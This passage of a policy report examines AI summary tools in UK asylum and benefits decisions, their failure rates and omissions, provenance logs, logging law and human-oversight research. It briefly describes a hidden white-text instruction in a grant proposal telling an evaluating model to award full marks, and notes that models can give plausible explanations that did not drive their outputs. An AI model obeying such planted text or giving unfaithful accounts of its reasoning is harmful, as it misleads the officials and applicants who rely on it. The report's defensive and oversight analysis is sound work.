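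That leaves 19 of the 203 summaries that neither passed nor failed at first. They were probably the flagged ones. If so, 64 summaries needed a second review (the 45 failures and these 19), and 8 were still waiting for one. This is an inference from the totals, but it fits the procedure and would explain why there were more second reviews than first failures.

The failure rate depends on how one counts. The ranges below use Wilson's method, a standard way of estimating how far a sample's percentage might be from the true one. The calculation is based on the assumption that the specialists picked the 203 at random.

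| What counts as a fault | Number out of 203 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Did not pass the first review | 64 | 32% | 26% to 38% |
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

Even the lowest of these is above the pilot's 9%. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners comparing the pilot's figure with the 22% and 15% figures, and notes that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. The comparison is loose because the 9% is also an estimate and the specialists in the pilot applied a different standard. But the live results give no sign that the tool improved between pilot and launch.

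If all 45 summaries that failed the first review had a second one, at least 15 must have passed it. Assuming nobody had corrected the text in between, trained specialists with the transcript in front of them disagreed about whether the summary was good enough in at least a third of these cases. An ordinary caseworker trying to save time can hardly be expected to do better.

The sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show that the problem is not rare, although critics have stressed how small it is. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts it at 0.3% of all the summaries generated. That figure assumes a total of about 70,000 summaries, based on an average of 17,515 cases handled each month, and the total may be too high if the department counts the same case in more than one month. The precision of a random sample, however, depends mostly on how many items it contains.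 How the specialists chose the summaries matters more than how many they chose. If they picked summaries that looked odd, the true failure rate is lower than 22%, and if they picked short, simple interviews, it is higher.

The small share matters because sampling so few summaries protects hardly anyone. In the pilot, a specialist stopped each bad summary she noticed, but in live use almost every summary reaches the official without a specialist having looked at it. The summaries do have some quality assurance, contrary to what Open Rights Group says, but it measures the problem and does little to prevent it.

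Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and 17% were faulty, officials would have received 1,700 bad ones. They may have noticed many of these but had no time to report them, or they may not have noticed them.

### A summary can leave out the main facts and still pass

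The specialists mark each summary on a form with five criteria. In September 2026 the Home Office said that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid", or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the transcript. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

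A summary can have a serious gap and still be useful for orienting an official. It could tell her that the claimant is a political activist who fears the police, but omit that the police tortured him. The department could reply that a summary with a serious gap would fail because it would not be useful, but that is true of only some summaries. In the walking case, "can walk 50 metres" agrees with the record as far as it goes and tells the official roughly how mobile the claimant is, so it could well pass both tests.

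The pilot was stricter on this point because specialists could remove a summary for missing information. The live failure rate of 22% therefore probably understates how many summaries omit something important. The department already has the relevance scores and could publish them now. It could also make a low score a reason to fail, and the only drawback for the department would be a worse headline figure.

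Outsiders have little other information about the tool. The Home Office has refused to release its prompt, the standing instruction on what the model should look for. The department also refused a request for information about how it had evaluated the pilots. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner upheld that refusal, accepting that the law protects policy still in development and information that others had given in confidence. The ruling was about access to documents, not the quality of the evaluation.

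### Reading everything in less time

Ministers say both that officials read all the evidence and that summaries save 23 minutes per transcript. Illingworth points out that the pilot measured the time saved on reading, and argues that officials save this time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the record.

The summary may simply have helped officials read the transcripts faster. Those who had one still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so on average they did not skip it.

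The summary's effect depends largely on whether the official deciding the claim also conducted the interview. In Tuckett's survey of 252 decision-makers, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same official does both. For these officials the summary is a reminder, which is how users described it in the pilot. An official who heard the claimant describe the police visits may notice that the summary omits them, but one who takes over a colleague's case has no memory of the interview and gets her first impression of the claimant from the summary.

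Officials also forget more of an interview the longer they wait to decide the case, so a summary meant as a reminder increasingly becomes their main source. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

Officials work under pressures that encourage shortcuts. In the same survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said its quality, and 11% said both. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. In the year to May 2025, decision-makers left at a rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. An official who is behind on her targets will be tempted to skim the transcript if the summary looks complete.

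To catch this, the department relies on the quality checks that Norris described to Parliament. But Tuckett reports that routine checks now cover 2% of decisions, down from a target of 3.5%. A reviewer who has the file and the decision letter also cannot tell whether the official read page 37. The reviewer would more easily spot a letter that never mentions the transcript than one that rests on a plausible but incomplete account.

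Officials appear to overlook evidence even without AI. In August and September 2025, a central team examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. The exercise was small, and Tuckett treats it cautiously. Still, it gives reason to doubt that officials read thoroughly without AI, and that a written rule would make them do so once they have a summary.

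The Home Office's latest reply was an October 2026 statement to WIRED magazine, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". The department monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

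"Navigating" was a poor description of the pilot version, which summarised what the claimant had said without showing officials where in the transcript he had said it. The word would fairly describe an index, or a summary that cited a paragraph of the transcript for every statement.

The department's two claims can both be true, most plausibly for an official who conducted the interview and is refreshing her memory soon afterwards, but the evidence it has published does not show that they are. The department could test this by giving officials transcripts they have not seen, some with a summary and some without, and asking them about facts the summaries omit. If the officials with summaries did just as well in less time, that would be evidence for the assistance view.

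The time saving has not shown up in the department's overall output either. Open Rights Group calculates that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Staffing, the mix of claims or policy changes could explain the fall, so it does not show that the tool slowed officials down.

### Searching policy instead of testimony

Asylum Policy Search, the companion tool, summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries. An official types a question and receives an answer with references. The department says officials must still open the full note, and that it limited the tool's functions so that they would not rely on it too much.

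Its pilot ran in two other units from October to December 2024. The 50 officials using the tool logged 270 cases, and the 30 working without it logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. In a survey with 39 replies, 79% were confident that the answers represented the notes accurately and 5% were not, but only 54% wanted to keep using the tool. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

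This pilot compared better-matched groups, which were closer in size and had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim. It otherwise had the same weaknesses, including self-reported times and units chosen for convenience.

Searching policy notes is a safer use than summarising an interview because references let the official check the answer, and the notes are mostly public, so a claimant's lawyer can check them too. But an error in policy search can affect more claims. If the tool shortened "the police protect this group in the capital" to "the police protect this group", it could damage the claim of everyone in the group who comes from outside the capital. The official would find the missing words only if she opened the note.

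Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability had "varied" since its full launch in July 2025. In the survey, 38% of decision-makers had used it. Respondents were also asked about any AI tools they had used, not just this one. Among those who gave a view, 52% agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant and 15% disagreed. Inspectors also found that some officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, which the department does not allow. Banning an approved tool could push more officials towards software that nobody is checking.

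Oversight of policy search seems to have weakened. In April 2026 Norris said specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended. Country notes change whenever conditions do, so a tool that answered correctly last year can give a wrong answer today even if the software hasn't changed.

### Emphasis that shifts with the person

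It is hard to measure whether a summary changes a record's emphasis, because a researcher needs to know what the emphasis should have been. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, avoided this problem in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took care records for 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions therefore had to come from the model.

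Rickman tested two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, alongside two older ones. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of his measures, while Gemma showed the largest of the four. Gemma's summaries of men contained more about physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. In one pair of summaries, based on records that were identical except for gender, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

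A council official deciding who gets help at home could read both summaries, find nothing false in either, and give the man more care. Neither source links nor a careful reading of one file would reveal the bias, which appears only when someone compares the two versions. This is good evidence for the scrutiny view's claim that audits can find faults that no individual reviewer could. The contrast between the models also suggests that slanted emphasis is avoidable. An authority could run Rickman's test before it buys a system and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

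Researchers could use the same method on asylum interviews, swapping the claimant's gender, nationality or religion where the account would still make sense, and comparing the summaries. The Home Office has said its equality assessments for both tools show compliance with its legal duties, but it has not published the assessments.

### Qualifications that disappear

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models, with the originals. They looked for summaries that lost qualifications and so claimed more than the source did, for instance by turning "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients".

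Most of the models often overgeneralised, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so at rates ranging from 26% to 73%. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in summaries written by models as in those written by people. Newer models tended to do worse.

ChatGPT-4o matters here because Open Rights Group has identified GPT-4o, the model behind it, as the one in both asylum tools. The rates for scientific papers may not carry over to interviews, but asylum evidence contains many limits of the kind the models dropped. If a summary shortens "The police in my town took bribes from them", a claim about one place, to "the police took bribes", an official may look for support in the wrong country note. A PIP claimant's "on most days" is a similar limit, and the legal test depends on it.

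A newer model may not solve this. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, readers found human summaries more faithful than those written by models much more recent than GPT-4o. Replacing the model in the asylum tools would probably reduce some errors, but the department would have to measure again, because the pilot and the 203 live checks would not reliably show how the new version performs.

### When a missed fact closes the case

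An omission from one of the Disclosure and Barring Service's referral summaries can help the person under suspicion. If a referral describes three minor complaints and one serious allegation, and the summary leaves out the allegation, the case may look too weak to pursue.

The overall error rate is a poor guide for a tool like this. If it summarised 1,200 referrals in a month and missed the decisive fact in 1% of them, it would be 99% accurate, but 12 cases would be at risk of closing early. A sample of cases that ended in barring would not include any that closed early. To find those, the service would need to take a random sample of the referrals it closed at the first look and have someone read the originals without the summary.

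The safest arrangement is to let staff use a summary to speed up a case, but require them to read the referral itself before closing one. They could rely on the summary to move an alarming referral to the front of the queue, because someone will then read the whole file anyway.

### When extraction is safer than summary

Extraction largely avoids invented content and lost qualifications, because software can automatically compare the copied text with the source and reject anything that does not match. It also reduces changes in emphasis, since the official reads the claimant's words and not the model's. However, an extraction tool can still overlook a passage, just as a summary can.

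It works best for facts with a fixed form and undisputed relevance, such as names, dates of birth, arrest dates and medical report reference numbers. It works less well for facts that people express in many ways. A claimant may describe torture without using the word, or mention it only while explaining why he missed an appointment. *Gavel* found the same difference in long legal files.

How much of the record the tool copies matters as much as whether it copies at all. In the walking case, a field that held only the distance would mislead as much as the summary, while one that copied the whole sentence would keep the mention of pain. Where passages in the record conflict, as they did in *PS v SSWP*, the tool should show all of them and leave the choice to the official.

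For an asylum interview, this suggests something like the barristers' index, but with the passages on each event copied out in the order the claimant spoke them, along with the question that prompted each answer. The official would have to read more than with a summary, so the department would save less time. But she could check the document quickly, and it would add nothing to what the claimant said and leave her to decide what his hesitations mean.

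A summary is still reasonable as a reminder for an official who interviewed the claimant last week, or as an overview for a judge in a lawsuit where both sides will correct its errors. It is also fairly safe for background material that cannot affect the result. It is least suitable when the official has never met the claimant, the case depends on whether she believes him, and nobody who knows the facts will see the summary before she decides.

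Extraction can mislead the official when a field is empty. A blank beside "previous arrests" could mean that the claimant said he had never been arrested, that nobody asked him, or that the tool missed his answer. The form should quote the claimant's denial if the tool finds one, and show "no passage found" if it finds no answer, so that the official knows to look for herself.

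## What a provenance log must record, and what it cannot show

A judge or inspector who wants to know whether an official relied on the evidence or on the summary usually has only the decision letter. The letter gives reasons for the result, but its author may never have seen evidence that the summary left out. A provenance log is a separate record, most of which the software writes during the work. Without one, an organisation may be unable to explain its own documents, as West Midlands Police found in January 2026.

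### The football match that never happened

West Midlands Police wrote a report for Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend its match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. According to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*, the report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The false claim helped justify a ban on the away fans.

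Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. He later had to correct this in a letter, covered in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, admitting that Microsoft's Copilot had produced the claim. In the part of the letter that appears in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he wrote that he had learned this only while preparing the force's reply to the police inspectorate.

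The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the inspectorate on 27 November to examine the force's intelligence about the match. She received its letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), on 14 January, and then said that she had lost confidence in Guildford. The invented match was one of several failings. *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026), in The Irish Times, reports that the chief inspector also found that the force did not engage enough with the Jewish community before the ban.

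A required source link would have exposed the invented match before the report went out. Nobody could have linked it to a fixture list or a police record, and the blank field would have given someone a reason to check. A field naming the software would have let Guildford give MPs the right answer the first time.

A log covers only the software that writes to it. If a police officer pastes text from Copilot into a report, the log for the force's approved assistant won't include it. The force would therefore have to require a source for every factual claim in the finished report, whoever or whatever wrote it.

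### Ten things to record

A useful log for a government assistant records the source documents, the instruction, the model and its settings, the passages supplied, the output, the source links, the sources opened, the edits, the official's response, and the final decision.

The software can fill in the first four before the model writes anything. It lists each document with its version, because claimants send new evidence and staff replace bad scans. It can also store a hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It saves the full instruction, since a few words can determine whether the summary mentions pain. It records the exact version of the model, because a supplier can change the model behind a product name without telling the officials who use it. Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a change log with the reasons for each update. The software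 records the settings, including the "temperature", which controls how often it picks a less likely next word. It also records which passages the model received, because a search step or a length limit may have left some out.

The log has to keep the output itself. Running the same model again on the same file may produce different wording, so a department that saved only the model and the file could not be sure what text the official saw.

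Each statement in the output then needs a source link, with the page number and a copy of the whole sentence it is based on. If the software stored only the matching words, the link in the walking case would lead to "can walk 50 metres" and appear to support the summary.

The last four fields concern the official. The software can record which pages she opened and what she changed, but she has to write her own reason for accepting or rejecting a statement. She should write it at the time, because courts distrust reasons that appear after a challenge begins. The log also records the final decision and her name. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says they should instead name a reviewer and specify her authority to decide, the events that should make her intervene, and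 whom she should contact if the system goes wrong.

### The log entry for the walking case

This invented entry covers one statement in the summary of the claimant's file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source documents | Claim file, 60 pages, version 2, with fingerprint |
| Instruction | Mobility summary, version 14: "State how far the claimant can walk and any aids used. Be brief." |
| Model and settings | Supplier's model, exact version number, temperature 0 |
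| Passages supplied | Pages 1 to 60, nothing removed |
| Output | Statement 6: "Can walk 50 metres" |
| Source link | Page 37: "can walk 50 metres but with pain on most days" |
| Sources opened | Pages 1 to 9 and page 22 |
| Edits | None |
| Official's response | Accepted at 10:42. Reason: "Matches claim form" |
| Final decision | 8 points for moving around, standard rate, 10:51, with the official's name |

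Anyone who compares the output with the linked sentence can see the six missing words. The entry also shows that the model received page 37, so the search step was not at fault. The instruction listed distance and walking aids but not pain or frequency, and it called for a brief answer, which helps explain the omission. The official never opened page 37, and her reason does not mention pain, so there is no sign that anyone made the judgement the law requires.

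The department can now reopen the claim, correct the instruction, and find every other claim summarised under version 14. Without the version number, it would know that some summaries had left out pain, but not which ones.

Suppose instead that the official had opened page 37 and written, "Pain on most days, but slight, and it does not slow her down." The output and the 8 points would be the same, but she would have made the judgement herself. A log that stored only the summary and the result would look the same for both decisions.

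### When the link does not support the statement

A source link may cite a passage that doesn't exist, which software can detect by searching the file for the quoted words. The passage may also exist but support less than the summary claims. For example, the summary may say "Police went to his uncle's house twice to look for him" but link to a sentence in which the claimant only thinks they were looking for him. Or the passage may support the summary but be out of date, such as a form from before the claimant's health got worse. Software that only matches text would miss the last two problems.

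Published error rates are little help to an authority choosing an assistant in 2026. Niu cites 2024 tests of legal research tools that answer questions from retrieved documents, which found hallucination rates of roughly 17% to 33%. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the tests covered legal research, not case files. The Home Office's pilot of its policy search tool is also little help, because users reported whether they got enough references, and references can look sufficient without supporting the answer.

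An authority therefore has to measure how often its own links fail. Two officials could each read the same 200 randomly chosen links and mark whether the linked passage fully supports the statement. If 10 of the passages did not, the failure rate in the sample would be 5%, and the rate across all the authority's links would probably be between 3% and 9%.

Even a low failure rate per link can leave many summaries with at least one bad link. If a summary contains 20 statements, each with one link that has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a 1% failure rate per link, the chance is still about 18%. The authority should report both the failure rate per link and the share of summaries with at least one bad link, because an official relies on the whole summary.

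A second AI model could check far more links than officials can. But it would probably be poor at noticing omissions, like the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested. It might catch "60 metres" where the file has 50, yet pass "can walk 50 metres" because every word is in the file.

### Recording what the assistant left out

Source links cannot show what was left out, so Niu proposes recording exclusions as well, and calls this an audit of "negative provenance". For each important output, the system would produce an "evidence bundle" with three lists: the material the model received, the material a search step found but ranked too low to include, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard code for the reason, such as duplication, age or length.

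In a benefits office, the system might exclude a claimant's older physiotherapy letter under a rule that favours recent evidence. That could be reasonable in one case, but an auditor who looked at the codes across 10,000 claims might find that the rule regularly removed the only description of a claimant's pain. Officials who see one file at a time would probably miss the pattern.

The auditor would not need access to the model's inner workings, and could often work from basic details of each excluded document instead of its full text. The department would have to store many more records, and somebody would have to study them. Niu accepts that verification slows the work and regards some friction as necessary for keeping control.

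However, the proposal covers only what happens before the model starts writing. In the walking case, page 37 was in the model's input, but the model dropped the qualification while writing, so the evidence bundle would show nothing wrong.

A department could partly fill this gap by using the source links in reverse to list the passages that no statement relies on. If the summary of the invented asylum interview contained only "He has never been arrested", the list would include the claimant's account of the police visits to his uncle's house. For a 60-page file the list could be very long, and a busy official would soon ignore it. It would work better if it covered only passages relevant to the legal test, such as mentions of police or threats in an asylum interview. Someone would have to choose those topics and might choose badly, but an auditor could inspect the choice.

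### From a list of events to a record of the judgement

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for provenance records in 2013. Its three basic elements are entities, such as page 37 or the summary; activities, such as generating the summary; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or software responsible. Standard relationships connect them. For example, a summary "was generated by" an activity that "used" page 37. An official "acted on behalf of" the Secretary of State, a relationship that fits the Carltona principle well.

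An auditor can follow the connections in either direction, from a decision back to its evidence or from a faulty instruction forward to every decision it affected. Departments with different software could also exchange their logs, but they would first have to agree on what counts as one entity, since a file could be recorded as one or as 60. The log can record that a summary used page 37, but not whether the summary represented that page fairly.

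Reviewability, a framework that Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed in 2021, covers more than the software. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how they divide an automated decision process into stages (commissioning, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them) and ask what the organisation should record at each stage. In the walking case, the log entry contains the instruction that left out pain, but records from earlier stages might show who wrote that instruction and whether anybody tested it on claimants with fluctuating pain. Those records would matter in a complaint that the department had not made reasonable inquiries about its own system. The framework does not prescribe a format, so each authority has to design its own records, and a reviewer has to work out what happened from several of them.

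Brandes wants a reader to be able to understand a decision from one record and the items it cites. The record should answer ten questions:

- What did somebody claim?
- Why was the matter not already settled?
- What material did the decision-maker consider?
- Who decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
- What was the result, and how far does it extend?
- What does the result not establish?
- What must remain true for the result to hold?
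- Could somebody else repeat the decision?
- How can somebody challenge it?

The entry for the walking case covers several of these questions but omits why the matter was unsettled and how the official applied the rule. To include them, she would have to write that the file leaves open how much the pain limits the claimant's walking, and explain why she judged the walking acceptable. She could hardly do that from "can walk 50 metres". She would also have to state that 8 points does not mean the claimant walks without pain, which would help the next official who reviews the award.

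Officials may fill in the boxes without thinking. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an existing format checker. It rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including some with empty answers or contradictory fields. Brandes designed the faults, so these numbers do not predict error rates in real offices, but the test shows that a nearly empty record can pass a format check.

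Real records have the same problem. Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had submitted to an EU database after restricting users' content or accounts. Eighteen contained no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field for the facts. The sample is small and these were not government decisions, but a benefits office with a backlog might well produce similar entries.

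More thorough checks would reject blank or contradictory fields, and a careful reader could spot stock phrases, but neither would necessarily detect a well-written lie. Brandes rewrote a record to turn a split vote into a unanimous one, and the altered record passed every check. Only a separate record outside the decision-maker's control could expose the change, so the software, not the official, should record which pages she opened.

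### Proving that nobody altered the log

A department that controls its own log can rewrite it. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, and one recounted staff changing them in bulk before an audit and reversing the changes afterwards. Ordinary software logs are of little use if a regulator asks months later for proof that nobody has changed them, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

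Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a solution for agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agency publishes a signed list of fingerprints for the approved model, scoring guide and instruction.
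2. When a proposal arrives, the system takes its fingerprint, strips out hidden text, and takes the fingerprint of the cleaned version.
3. The sealed environment loads the model and instructions, and the processor signs a statement of exactly what it loaded. This is called remote attestation.
4. The model writes its evaluation. The sealed environment adds fingerprints of the input and output and a timestamp from a trusted outside service, and signs the whole bundle.
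5. An auditor compares the bundle with the published list and the original proposal.

The cleaning step is there because an applicant could use white text to hide an instruction to award full marks. The system keeps a report of anything suspicious it finds, so the applicant and the auditor can later see what it removed.

An outsider can also confirm, without reading the prompt, that the agency used the approved version. This could suit a department like the Home Office, which will not release the prompt for its summary tool. The check would show that the prompt had not changed since approval, but not whether the prompt was good.

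The whole scheme has the same limit. For the walking case, the bundle would prove that the approved model received page 37 and wrote "can walk 50 metres", and that nobody had altered those words. It would be excellent evidence of how the error arose, but would not have prevented the error. The official's own decision would be in a separate record.

Sealed processing also makes the model slower. Bicakci does not measure by how much, and advises agencies to test it on their own workload. The agency has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and outsiders have to trust the agency unless another body keeps the list of approved fingerprints. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it.

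Bicakci recommends storing the bundles in an append-only log, which mathematically ties each new entry to the earlier ones so that later deletions and changes show up. A benefits department could do this with its ordinary logs, without the special hardware, and send copies of the fingerprints to an auditor. This would make it much harder to rewrite an entry after a claimant complains, though it would not prove which model ran.

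### What the law requires authorities to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and help the organisation using it monitor how it operates.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for systems that summarise asylum interviews or benefit claims, so their providers might comply with a log of technical events that does not show whether an official opened the transcript.

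Engineers have started to specify what these logs should contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each use of the model, identifying each version of the data, and giving every run that builds a model its own identifier. These measures would help a provider find a faulty input or notice that performance had drifted. They would not show how an official reached a decision. To show that, an authority needs the last four fields of the log in the walking case.

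The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many official decisions. In *RH*, the Upper Tribunal ruled more than two years after the DWP's refusal. If an assistant had summarised the claimant's file and the department had deleted the log after six months, the tribunal could not have found out what the official had read. An authority should keep its logs until the last possible appeal is over. The wording about the system's purpose seems to allow this.

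These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use before then unless their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A government that introduces an asylum summariser in 2026 could run it for almost four years, without significantly changing its design, before the Act requires a log. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, lists no changes to the logging articles.

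California already requires police to record part of the provenance of AI-written reports. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. It covers software that drafts a report from camera footage or an officer's dictation. *Penal Code section 13663* requires the report to disclose that AI wrote some or all of it and to name each program used. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

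For as long as the police agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the law, says a judge or defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final report to see what the officer wrote and what the software wrote. EFF had accused vendors of designing their products to hide the difference. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors.

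Keeping the draft costs little, and the retention period is much better than a flat six months. A similar rule for benefits would preserve the summary in the walking case for as long as the decision is kept, so anyone with the file could find the missing words.

But the law does not require the agency to keep the instruction, the model version, intermediate drafts, or the name of each person who edited the text. It defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI. If an officer dislikes that text and has the software write another, the agency has to keep only the first. A defence lawyer comparing that draft with the signed report could then mistake the software's changes for the officer's own corrections. Lawmakers elsewhere could fix this by requiring agencies to keep every version the software generates.

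### What a complete log still leaves open

Records of how long an official kept a document open can show that she did not read it carefully, but not that she did. Caputo suggests looking at how quickly officials approve outputs, since a pace that no human could match is evidence that they are not checking. An official who approved a 50-page interview after three minutes almost certainly did not read it, though she may already have known its contents because she interviewed the claimant. One who kept it open for an hour may not have read it either, since she could have left page 37 on the screen while she took a phone call.

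Caputo would also monitor how often each official overrides the system. An official who never overrides it may be rubber-stamping, or she may have received only sound suggestions. To tell which, an auditor has to know which suggestions were wrong.

The assistant's own explanations need similar caution. Caputo warns that a model can give plausible reasons that did not produce its output. Suppose the assistant suggests 8 points and gives as a reason that the claimant walks without a stick. The model generated that reason in the same way as any other text, and the score may have depended only on the walking distance.

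An auditor can test this by changing the file so that the claimant needs a stick, then running the model again. Under the PIP rules, someone who can walk the same distance only with an aid scores 10 points instead of 8. If the suggestion stays at 8, the stick did not affect it, regardless of the explanation given. Caputo proposes such checks on similar cases, as well as checking that the cited evidence is in the record. The log makes the test possible by recording the file, the instruction and the model version, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then.

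A log that records few errors can also mislead. Niu studied ten countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that as governments put more of their services online, the public record became less likely to contain any AI incident. Where there were incidents, their rate did not clearly fall. With so few countries, the pattern is only suggestive, and Niu cannot tell whether those governments had become safer or whether fewer of their incidents became public. The same doubt applies to the Home Office's inbox for reporting bad summaries, which is nearly empty.

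Logs also create privacy risks. A log that copied the claimant's whole file with every summary would create more copies of her medical records that could leak. The department could instead store page references, fingerprints, and copies of only the linked sentences. But a fingerprint cannot recreate a lost page, so the department would have to keep the original file for as long as it keeps the log.

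Officials also have reason to worry, because a log of every page they open and how long they spend on it tracks their working day in detail. Managers who put quantity first could use it to single out the slowest readers, who may be the most careful. Officials who know that the software counts pages may also click through all 60 pages without reading them, and the log would then not show whether they had reviewed the file.

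The department can reduce these risks by telling staff what it records and letting only auditors and people reviewing a particular decision see an individual official's page history. Managers could still receive figures for a whole team, such as the share of decisions in which officials accepted a summary without opening the source record. A high share might mean the team is careless, or that its targets leave no time to read the records.

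## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how the review screen can help

A log can show that an official accepted a wrong output only after someone has discovered the error. To learn how often officials notice errors, researchers study how people respond to advice with known faults. The results conflict. In some studies professionals follow bad advice, in others they reject good advice, and in one large experiment they did both.

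### Early doubts about human oversight

Most of the concern is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require a human to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a poor tool on the promise that somebody will check it, and later blame that person. Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require it to justify using the tool at all, produce evidence that its form of review works, and get public approval.

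The experiments from that period are less discouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three from the Netherlands in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were not, possibly because a recent scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits had made them wary.

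Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that, in real cases, staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

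In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

These studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one difference seems important. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them a reason to doubt a strange score. The radiologists had only the image, and the suggestion influenced how they saw it. An asylum official who interviewed the claimant is more like the hotline staff. An official who knows the claimant only through a summary has even less to go on than the radiologists, who could see the whole image.

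Advice can also make little difference either way. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers arranged for a judge to see a computer's risk assessment in randomly selected bail cases. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate.

### The European Commission's experiment with a biased adviser

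The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination, recruiting 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the study.

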